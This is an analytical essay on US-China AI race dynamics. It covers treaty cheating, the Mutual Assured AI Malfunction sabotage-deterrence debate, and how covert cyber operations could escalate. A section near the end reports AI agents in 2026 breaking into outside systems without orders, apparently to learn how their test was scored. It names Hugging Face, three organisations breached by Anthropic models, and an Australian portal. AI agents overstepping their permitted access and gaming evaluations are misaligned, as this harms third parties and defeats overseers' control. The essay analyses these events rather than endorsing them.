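In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons and came into force in 1975. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969. In about 1973 Soviet leaders nevertheless approved a large expansion of their programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later wrote that more than 30,000 people had worked for it.

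The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and laboratories could present weapons research as vaccine work. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Soviet programme worked in closed cities, which most maps left out and even citizens could not freely enter.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. The West got a clear inside account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

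Sixteen years therefore passed between the expansion and Pasechnik's defection. A 6 per cent annual chance of detection would give an average wait of about that long, and 6 per cent is below the 11 per cent threshold when *d* is 0.9. One case can't establish a rate, and Soviet leaders may have thought the chance was lower or higher. But the programme shows that a large state project can stay hidden behind civilian work for a long time, and that even a deadly accident may not expose it.

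The Soviet motive was partly fear. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said that the possibility of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put performance before safety. Many Soviet officials also doubted that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American agencies had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. It is unclear how much these reports influenced Soviet decisions, but if they had an effect, American deception helped to encourage the violation that the treaty was meant to prevent.

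The case differs from the repeated game in one important way, because the United States did not restart its own programme after the evidence came out. American leaders had concluded that biological weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. They preferred restraint even when the other side cheated, so the threat of permanent cheating by both sides was empty. The threat might be more credible with AI, because a country that caught its rival racing would have strong commercial and military reasons to speed up.

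Abraham and colleagues cite the convention as an example of rivals restraining themselves because they recognised a shared danger. The Soviet record weakens the example, because recognising the danger helped persuade both countries to sign but did not make the Soviet Union comply.

### Divided governments and mistaken beliefs

These games treat each country as a single player, but a company could break a limit without its government's knowledge, and an intelligence service might keep an old operation running while diplomats negotiate a new agreement. The rival would still see a broken promise, and punishing the whole country might weaken the officials who wanted to keep that promise. Internal divisions can also make cheating harder, because anyone who knows about a secret project could expose it, as Pasechnik did.

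More competitors usually increase the risk of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with high enmity and full information, the risk rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with five. When teams know only their own capability, however, adding rivals can reduce the risk. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to restrain several companies in each country, and perhaps other states too.

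The payoffs also depend on what leaders believe. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides agree on the prize and the danger. If only one government thinks the prize is worth the risk, it will accelerate. Its rival, expecting this, will accelerate too, even if it would prefer a slower pace. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to show it wouldn't use a decisive advantage against its rival. Convincing the rival could remove its reason for a preventive attack, but the rival has to judge the leading state's intentions before seeing how that state behaves with such power.

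Leaders may overestimate how much they would gain from an AI lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that such leads don't last, citing the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because test scores make the two countries look closer than they are. But a lead of several months that the rival keeps closing is still worth less than permanent dominance. If the temptation in the repeated game were 3.5 instead of 5, a 3 per cent chance of detection in each round would be enough to deter defection when *d* is 0.9.

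Building a powerful system and using it against a rival can also have different payoffs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, gives the example of nuclear weapons. If a country can take 2 units from an unarmed rival by spending 1 on weapons, both countries will build them, even though both would be better off if neither did. Once both are armed, using the weapons would destroy both countries. A country might therefore cheat on a training limit without intending to attack.

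Some rivals may prefer mutual restraint to winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They think racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, may not deliver dominance, and makes the other side more likely to race. They accept that racing might be justified if a rival were certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI somewhat supports their argument, since a government with other goals would gain less from a secret race.

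A country with these preferences is in what game theorists call a stag hunt. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, gives a version in which each side gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A side that defects alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0, so defecting against a partner that cooperates yields 1 point less than cooperating. If a country thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *r*, it expects 3*r* from cooperating and 2*r* + (1 − *r*) from defecting, so it should cooperate when *r* is more than a half.

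Even a country that wants restraint will cheat if it thinks its partner probably will. But evidence that the partner is keeping its word would persuade it to do the same. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, such evidence would not change a player's choice, because cheating on an honest partner gives a player the best outcome.

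## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that can't trust its rival to hold back can threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on that threat. They expect states to sabotage any AI project that looks likely to give a rival lasting dominance, and they argue that if every government expects this, none will dare to start such a project.

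The idea of using force against AI projects predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites as a precedent a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote that countries should agree to stop developing the most advanced AI and be willing to bomb a datacentre that broke the ban. His plan starts with an agreement, whereas MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, only governments that can damage each other's projects and know it.

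### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, on which each step is more open and more dangerous than the one before.

| Step | What the threatened state does | What the victim is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival is building and where | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Degrades training through hackers or insiders | Unexplained faults or a disappointing model |
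| Overt cyberattack | Disables a datacentre's cooling or power | A sudden shutdown that is plainly an attack |
| Strikes | Destroys datacentres with missiles or other weapons | Wrecked buildings |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks or threatens targets unrelated to AI | Open conflict |

Espionage does no damage, but a state needs it to find a rival's project before attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues call the later steps of escalation maiming attacks. A state that escalates slowly gives its rival several chances to back down. It also learns whether a weaker attack is enough, which Abecassis points out it may not know in advance.

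### Differences from nuclear deterrence

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), under which each nuclear power keeps enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to destroy the attacker afterwards. A state carries out that threat only in retaliation. Under MAIM, a state would attack before its rival had harmed anyone, because it might be too late once the rival had superintelligence.

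In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, published soon after the proposal, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: means of retaliation that survive a first strike, effective retaliation, and reliable control of the weapons.

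Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that this list describes retaliation, while MAIM depends on acting first. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a state that disables a rival's project in time doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. They also say it doesn't matter whether the victim can prove who did it, because the prospect of losing the project is itself a deterrent.

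This answers some of the seven points but not the most important ones. A state that acts first must still see the danger, recognise when to act and have an attack that works. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects to the reversal itself. He argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM is based on striking first.

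Without the nuclear comparison, the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) rests on five premises: that a rival's sole possession of superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, that the state could see this coming, that it could disable the rival's project, that it would do so, and that the rival would then back down.

### Fear of a rival's superintelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on how fast a state with superhuman scientists could invent new superweapons than on any particular one. They add that no promise of peaceful use would reassure a rival, and that American assurances, for example, would not comfort Moscow. They also say that the project's developers might lose control of it, a danger that would alarm the country's allies as well as its enemies.

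Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate a rival that can steal its models and still has nuclear weapons. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about the paper, Hendrycks accepts that dominance probably requires undermining nuclear deterrence, which he calls "a high bar".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could grow very quickly once AI systems did all the research. A defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, added that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a maiming attack too, because it reduces the gap between the two countries. On that view, if China keeps up by stealing, that supports the theory that states will not tolerate a large gap.

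Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, so even a large lead in AI might take years to become a military advantage. If he is right, there may never be a moment when a rival has to act or lose everything.

The premise, however, is about what governments believe, and they could believe in a sudden danger that isn't real. Mazarr notes that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no decisive moment approaching. *We’re all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay from autumn 2026, mentions that China's minister of state security had just written that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Worrying about hacking does not necessarily mean fearing the loss of all power to a superintelligence, but it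 could be enough to justify spying and low-level sabotage.

### Seeing it coming

Jason Ross Arnold makes the most detailed criticism on this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that governments would watch chips and datacentres because these are easy to count, and could miss an advance in algorithms. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though US agencies had been following Chinese AI for years. Work spread over a dozen or more laboratories is even harder to follow, and a government that fears sabotage has a strong reason to make its programme look weaker than it is.

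False alarms could start a fight. Arnold imagines China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, and Washington mistaking this for a rush towards superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose an intelligence agency detects 90 per cent of real bids for dominance, and wrongly reports a bid in 5 per cent of the years without one. If a real bid happens in 2 per cent of years, true alarms occur in 1.8 per cent of years and false ones in 4.9 per cent, so only about 27 per cent of alarms are genuine.

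Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that it comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. This is only partly convincing. A government with no plan to sabotage its rival might respond to a false alarm by spending more on its own research, whereas one that had prepared attacks and promised to use them would be under pressure to launch them.

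Hendrycks is more confident about large projects, arguing in his forum post that a rival would easily detect an American "Manhattan Project" for AI and would sabotage it. The project's datacentres would be hard to hide, but a satellite can show that a datacentre is busy without showing whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to develop the next model.

Inspectors could tell the difference, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular because, without inspections, the state can't see whether a project has crossed a line, so it can't credibly threaten to attack the project for crossing it. He says the state would instead have to threaten something it can see, such as ordinary datacentres or targets unrelated to AI. A rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

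The problem may be less circular than this suggests. A threat can have some deterrent effect without perfect information, and a rival running a harmless project might accept inspections to avoid a mistaken attack. But it would have to trust the inspectors not to use their access to steal its methods.

### Where the red line lies

A red line is an act that a state says or implies it will respond to. The clearest one in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from present-day research in which AI only assists, and describe a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state building the next generation on their own.

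Abecassis argues that this line comes too late, because superintelligence might follow within weeks. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a rival could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A calculation supports both objections. Suppose AI does a share *f* of a laboratory's research in almost no time while people do the rest at their old pace. Overall, research then goes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast. It goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, but ten times as fast at 90 per cent and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent.

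Most of the acceleration would therefore come at the very end, which is a reason to put the line there. But a foreign government would have to distinguish a laboratory at 90 per cent from one at 99, and its rival could reach either figure one percentage point at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

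Moving the line earlier creates other difficulties. Abecassis notes that AI improves at many tasks at once, so a model trained to write better software may also be better at AI research. Its developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do, and they can improve it after training by giving it better tools. A ban on models capable of automating research would therefore also rule out much ordinary progress.

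Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state can deter sabotage-worthy behavior without drawing a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft flying near the borders of NATO countries. NATO hasn't specified exactly what would lead it to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that NATO never would.

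The absence of an attack on the grid is weak evidence, because rivals may have had no reason to attack it in peacetime. The NATO example is better, but a Russian pilot who is unsure where the line is loses little by staying further away, while a laboratory that stops well short of automated research may give up the most valuable advance in its field.

In a Lawfare interview, Kevin Frazier suggested that a system vastly better than people at hacking or making biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM. Hendrycks answered, "It would depend," which a government can't plan around. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" wouldn't work, and want governments to clarify their thresholds through regular talks.

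### Slowing a project or stopping it

The threat of sabotage can deter a state only if sabotage could do enough damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could, because AI companies have poor security, their datacentres are too large and hot to bury easily, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

Abecassis thinks an attacker could usually only cause a delay. A company whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier checkpoint, and if malicious software starts destroying its chips, engineers can turn off the power. He also cites role-playing exercises about a race to superintelligence, in which American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other but both kept advancing, though more slowly. He had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. This is weak evidence because the players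 were not real governments, but it is consistent with the modest delays that covert sabotage seems likely to cause.

According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Stopping only one company's next model would require hitting far fewer, perhaps one or two. But the other sites would keep running, and the government could give their chips to the company that was attacked.

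The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a state from pursuing advanced AI. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys. So a state threatened with sabotage might as well try to build it.

Suppose dominance is worth *V* to a state, the project costs *C*, and sabotage stops it with probability *s*. If sabotage succeeds, the rival may also inflict a wider punishment *H*, such as attacks on other industries. If it fails, the state has superintelligence and nobody can punish it. Backing down is worth *R*. The state backs down if

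(1 − *s*)*V* − *C* − *sH* < *R*

which means that the chance of successful sabotage has to satisfy

*s* > (*V* − *C* − *R*) ÷ (*V* + *H*)

With *V* at 100 and *C* at 5, the formula gives these results:

| Value of backing down (*R*) | Wider punishment (*H*) | Chance of success that sabotage must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 0 | 100 | 48% |
| 40 | 0 | 55% |
| 40 | 100 | 28% |

Rehman and colleagues describe the case in the top row. If backing down is worth nothing and the state risks only its project, the threatened sabotage has to be almost certain to succeed to deter it. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to rely on wider punishment, as in the second row, and that this is much more likely to escalate uncontrollably than attacks limited to the project.

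As the third row shows, backing down is worth more to a state if its rival holds back too, because the state then keeps its security and much of AI's ordinary benefit. MAIM is therefore much more plausible as a way to enforce a mutual limit than as a way to make one side surrender.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to divert money from research to protection. If it refused inspections and continued despite early attacks, it would also reveal that it was seeking dominance. But a state might protect itself just as heavily because it feared an unjustified attack, so its rival could easily misread the evidence.

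### The will to attack

Hacking a rival's AI companies would take little political courage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that, as part of their jobs, intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and military hackers prepare to disrupt it.

Governments would be much slower to attack openly. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people see training a model as normal business and bombing a datacentre as an outrage. They also cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja offer the same kind of vague threat as proof that ambiguity works. If ambiguity does work, the US threat would discourage China from cutting the power to an American training run as well as from attacking the rest of the grid.

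According to Delaney, China's long-range missiles don't seem capable of a strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. If China fired a conventional missile at a datacentre, Washington might think a nuclear attack was under way before the warhead hit. The Chinese government might not take that risk even if it were sure of its intelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' description of MAIM as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, a state that sabotages a rival seeking total dominance is defending itself against an aggressor.

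That defence is strongest if the rival is making a bid for dominance and the attacker can show it. A government acting on an uncertain report would have a weaker case, and its victim would probably call the attack unprovoked. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that both sides would watch each other with growing suspicion until they reached a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This is a general problem in the theory of preventive war.

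States are therefore most willing to carry out the attacks that do the least damage. Two rivals may well hack each other's laboratories for years without either being willing to do what would stop a project.

### Whether the rival gives way

Delaney thinks the United States would have good reasons to back down. Most Americans care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and their government could keep most of what it wants if both countries remained powerful. China could make a settlement easier by slowing its own work too. American leaders could present the settlement as a response to their own safety concerns, which would be less humiliating than yielding to a threat.

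American politicians might also refuse, because they could fear looking weak or think China was bluffing. China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Wildeford and Delaney describe a defiant American strategy, in which Washington could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI companies, protect and disperse their datacentres, and hide its progress so that China didn't know when or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

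In a September 2026 Bloomberg column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both crash. A driver who is certain that the other will keep going does best to swerve, so each tries to convince the other that he will never swerve. Kluth quotes President Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins." A leader who believes that, or wants rivals to think he does, will be slow to give way.

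Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran is not encouraging on this point either. Iran went on enriching uranium after Stuxnet, and when Iran threatened Stargate UAE, the Emirati government planned to disperse and fortify the project rather than abandon it. Neither case involved a race to superintelligence, but in both the target tried to become harder to hurt. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such hardening as a warning sign and a reason for the other side to consider stronger measures.

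Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. A state that expected this would have a reason to hurry through the most dangerous stage, which is the opposite of what MAIM is supposed to achieve.

### Threats that depend on secret means

Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage the other must be common knowledge, meaning that each government knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they argue that the United States must make its threat against destabilising projects clear. But many of the operations on the escalation ladder work only while the victim is unaware of them.

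It is easier for a government to announce that it is willing to attack than to show that it is able to. If it shows a rival that it has access to the rival's training cluster, the rival will fix the vulnerability that allowed the access. A missile, by contrast, can be paraded through the capital without becoming less useful.

Suppose a state has three hidden ways into a rival's systems and reveals one to prove that it can sabotage them. The rival then searches all its systems. If each of the other two ways in has an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving the search, the state has a 25 per cent chance of losing both. The rival will not know whether any are left, so the demonstration may deter it less than the state had hoped.

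At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials reportedly alluded to Volt Typhoon's intrusions, which shows how hidden access can become a threat once it is discovered. US agencies had by then been publishing advice on how to find the intruders for more than a year, so the access was becoming less useful for actual sabotage.

The attacks that a state would be most willing to carry out are mostly ones that its rival could block if it knew about them. A state can threaten missile strikes openly, since knowing about a missile doesn't stop it. It could also point to a weakness that its rival can't quickly fix, such as a shortage of transformers or dependence on one chip supplier. But governments would be most reluctant to use missiles, and interference with supplies may be too slow to stop a training run already under way.

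A hidden attack also can't serve as a warning. If a company blames a failed training run on faulty chips, it will try again without learning that it has crossed a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. This is true in a limited sense, because a company that expects somebody to ruin its project has less reason to begin, even if it doesn't know who would do it. But they also say that early attacks can serve as a warning to a rival that has gone too far. This only works if the rival knows that it was attacked, by whom, and why.

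The attacker could explain itself privately to its rival after the attack. It would lose its deniability with the government most likely to retaliate, but could still avoid public blame. This might be the best use of the lower steps of the ladder, though the rival might simply repair the damage and remove the intruder.

Another solution is for both sides to leave their security gaps open. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of computer security among the policies that supporters of MAIM might favour. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects and stop one by hacking, with less need for missiles. Stopping at level 4 on RAND's security scale would leave room only for a foreign service's top-priority operations. However, an intruder who can sabotage a training run may also be able to copy the model's weights. A company or government that accepted MAIM on these terms would have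 to tolerate some theft in exchange for stability.

### Delaney's estimate

In reviewing the debate, Delaney assigned probabilities to a version of the argument in which the United States leads and China threatens. It has three premises:

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
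| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. Delaney chose these figures by judgement, without data on past AI conflicts, and multiplied them on the assumption that the premises are largely independent.

The three premises may not be independent. Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, which links the second premise to the third. The second and third figures are meant to apply only if the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the three figures is correct even if the premises are related. But this requires estimating, for example, how Americans would behave after China had already set back their AI industry by six months, which is hard to imagine accurately. If the three figures are instead separate impressions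 of how likely each premise is, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent.

A reader commenting on the review put the premises at 90, 95 and 70 per cent for a milder form of MAIM limited to low-level sabotage. These multiply to about 60 per cent, though the reader thought the premises were highly correlated. That reader put the chance of China resorting to direct strikes at only about 20 per cent. Another reader found even Delaney's first estimate too high, doubting that ageing party leaders would be confident enough in such an outlandish danger to risk a war over it. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on who makes it and on how severe an attack has to be to count.

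The second premise also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best. If the United States held back because it feared sabotage, China would not need to attack, and the premise would be false because no attacks would have caused a six-month delay. The 25 per cent is closer to an estimate of the chance that sabotage slows American AI and brings about a retreat than of the chance that the threat works on its own.

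The estimate also does not cover how long the arrangement would last. Delaney warns that a country might still attempt a secret breakout, and that preventing one would depend on verification, meaning ways of checking compliance that both sides accept.

### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is both a forecast that states will sabotage threatening AI projects and a recommendation that states keep those projects vulnerable to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper doesn't distinguish the two, and a defender who commented under their essay agreed that the paper could have been clearer.

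Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A general might expect China to attack American datacentres and conclude that the United States should defend them. A diplomat might doubt that governments will ever make such threats but wish they would, because the alternative is an unrestrained race.

Little evidence supports the forecast so far. No state is known to have sabotaged a training run, and Mazarr sees no sign that either government thinks in these terms yet. This doesn't refute the forecast, which is about a time when one country is close to dominance.

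Hendrycks and Khoja defend the recommendation by forecasting that states would attack each other's projects anyway, in a disorderly way. They say agreed escalation ladders, regular talks and inspections would make this less dangerous. If the forecast is wrong and states would otherwise tolerate each other's progress, preparing attacks and publicising threats could create the danger that the policy is meant to control.

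Even if the forecast is right, the recommendation depends on how one values the possible outcomes. Delaney compares three: MAIM escalates into nuclear war, MAIM leads to a joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. A slowdown would give researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its makers intend. It would also leave China with a larger share of the future, and people disagree about how good or bad that would be.

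Suppose that alignment has an 80 per cent chance of success after a slowdown and 50 per cent in a race, and that a nuclear war or a failure of alignment is worth nothing. If a future shared with China is as good as one dominated by the United States, MAIM is the better choice as long as its risk of nuclear war is below 37.5 per cent. At that risk, the chance of avoiding war and succeeding at alignment is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as the chance of success in a race. If the shared future is worth only 70 per cent as much, the limit falls to about 11 per cent. Someone who thinks a slowdown would do little for alignment would accept hardly any risk of war.

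These calculations also leave out other policies. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making American AI better able to survive an attack. Both proposals would reduce the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

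## How covert operations could escalate

A state that wants to be able to sabotage a rival's AI project has to break into the rival's systems long before doing any damage, and the rival may discover the intrusion in the meantime. This could lead to open conflict if the rival mistakes spying for preparation to attack, blames the wrong country, or retaliates against targets outside AI. A state might also strike first because it expects to be weaker later.

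### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), by the political scientist Ben Buchanan, examines how governments misread intrusions. It builds on the idea of the security dilemma. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours may feel threatened and arm too, leaving everyone less safe.

Buchanan argues that hacking is especially prone to escalation through misunderstanding. An attack on a complex network can take months or years to prepare, so a state that wants the option in wartime has to break in during peacetime. States also break into foreign networks for defense. Files leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA entered systems used by Chinese hackers to learn whom they were targeting. A victim that can't tell which purpose an intrusion serves may assume it is preparation for an attack and break into the other side's networks to find out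 more. The other side may then misread that intrusion in the same way.

With conventional weapons, a state can sometimes reassure its neighbours by relying on defences that can't be used to attack, such as fortresses. It can't offer the same reassurance about hidden access to a network, because access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage. If an American company found Chinese spies in its training cluster a week before a large run, it might have to postpone the run and rebuild its systems, even if the spies only wanted to learn whether it was close to automating AI research.

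An intrusion looks more threatening during a crisis. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a wargame set in 2027, begins with China's forces in effect quarantining Taiwan. At the same time, American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks US forces would need. American officials might then see a spy in an AI company as part of the same plan.

The public record supports Buchanan's account of mistrust better than it supports the idea that covert operations lead to war. American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon had gained access to infrastructure to prepare for an attack, and their public response was to issue warnings and advice on removing the intruders.

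### Blaming the wrong country

To attribute an intrusion, investigators compare the attacker's code, servers and working hours with those in earlier cases, and ask who would want what the attacker took. Intelligence agencies may add evidence from intercepted messages or a human source. Investigators usually state how confident they are in their answer, and their confidence may rise over weeks or months.

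Early suspicions about who is behind an intrusion can be badly wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators then traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who had been coaching them.

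Attackers can also plant false evidence. A program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features copied from North Korean malware. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found that the link to North Korea was forged. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, in the same indictment that covered the Ukrainian blackouts. Russia denies involvement.

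In an AI race, a third country might sabotage an American company, hoping Washington would blame Beijing. The saboteur could also be a competitor, a disgruntled employee or an activist who wants to stop AI development. Training runs also often fail on their own, so a suspected attack may not be sabotage.

In 2025 cyber wargames described by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less certain that a government was behind an attack. In the game involving Russia, one private security firm blamed Moscow with high confidence, another blamed politically motivated hackers, and the NSA had not reached a conclusion. Some players were still willing to accuse Russia publicly and start retaliating before they were certain, because the attack was severe.

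AI could make it harder to tell who was behind an attack. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, warn that confident attribution might become impossible, which would weaken deterrence because it depends on attackers expecting to be caught. They suggest that AI could help create weapons that are difficult to trace, or disinformation that hides who used them, though these are possibilities rather than findings.

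AI agents could make covert operations harder to attribute. An agent can write new code for each operation, so investigators can't rely on a programmer's habits to identify the attacker. It can run all night, so its hours of activity don't reveal its operator's time zone. The operator can also use a model from another country, so identifying the model doesn't identify the attacker. But an agent that runs on a company's service leaves records there, as in the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude.

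### Agents that broke in without orders

In 2026, AI agents from American laboratories broke into outside systems without anyone telling them to. In the largest known case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

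In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Agents from US laboratories also broke into an Australian government portal.

Australia is an American ally, and Hugging Face could deal with OpenAI as one company with another. But a Chinese ministry that found hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American computers would probably suspect the US government. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that when Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. China had already accused the NSA of breaking into its national time centre.

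Washington might truthfully reply that a test had gone wrong, but it would say the same to cover up a real operation. To be believed, it would have to offer evidence that meant giving something up. The agents' messages to each other would help, since they record what the agents did and why, but releasing them might reveal the company's methods, and Chinese investigators could suspect that someone had edited them. A visible sacrifice, such as OpenAI's two-week pause of some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, might be more persuasive because it would be an expensive way to maintain a cover story.

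Relations between the two countries would also affect how China received the explanation. A document published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, argues that talk of an "AI race" makes it politically difficult to cooperate without seeming to concede an advantage, and that trust is becoming harder to rebuild. A Chinese official who accepted an American explanation might look naive at home.

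An intelligence service could give an AI agent a loosely worded goal, release it near a rival's network, and call the damage an accident. The more often AI agents escape by mistake, the more plausible that excuse would be.

Investigators may not have enough time during a crisis to identify the attacker. OpenAI had access to its agents' records, but it did not conclude that the agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. A foreign victim without those records might need much longer.

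*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that explored such a delay. Four groups of 10 to 16 people played senior US officials advising the president in the same two-hour scenario. In the first half, a massive cyberattack hit the United States and nobody could identify the attacker. About a week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

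In an exercise with four groups, players favoured very different responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists or a rogue AI. These responses were incompatible. For example, retaliating against China would make it harder to get Chinese help with AI agents spreading through both countries' networks. Many players also thought the government would need AI companies to help analyse the agents, because most of the experts work there. The exercise shows that a week of uncertainty about the attacker could matter a great deal, though four groups are too few to show how often leaders would choose wrongly.

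### Retaliation outside AI

A government that wants to retaliate in kind for sabotage of its AI projects may have no suitable target. The attacker's own AI projects may be smaller, better hidden or less important to it, so the victim may attack something else. According to the NSA, Iran responded to attacks on its nuclear programme by disrupting American banks.

Retaliation in a different field can be milder than the original act. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials and closed two Russian compounds. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike. US forces reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead, which let him respond without killing anyone.

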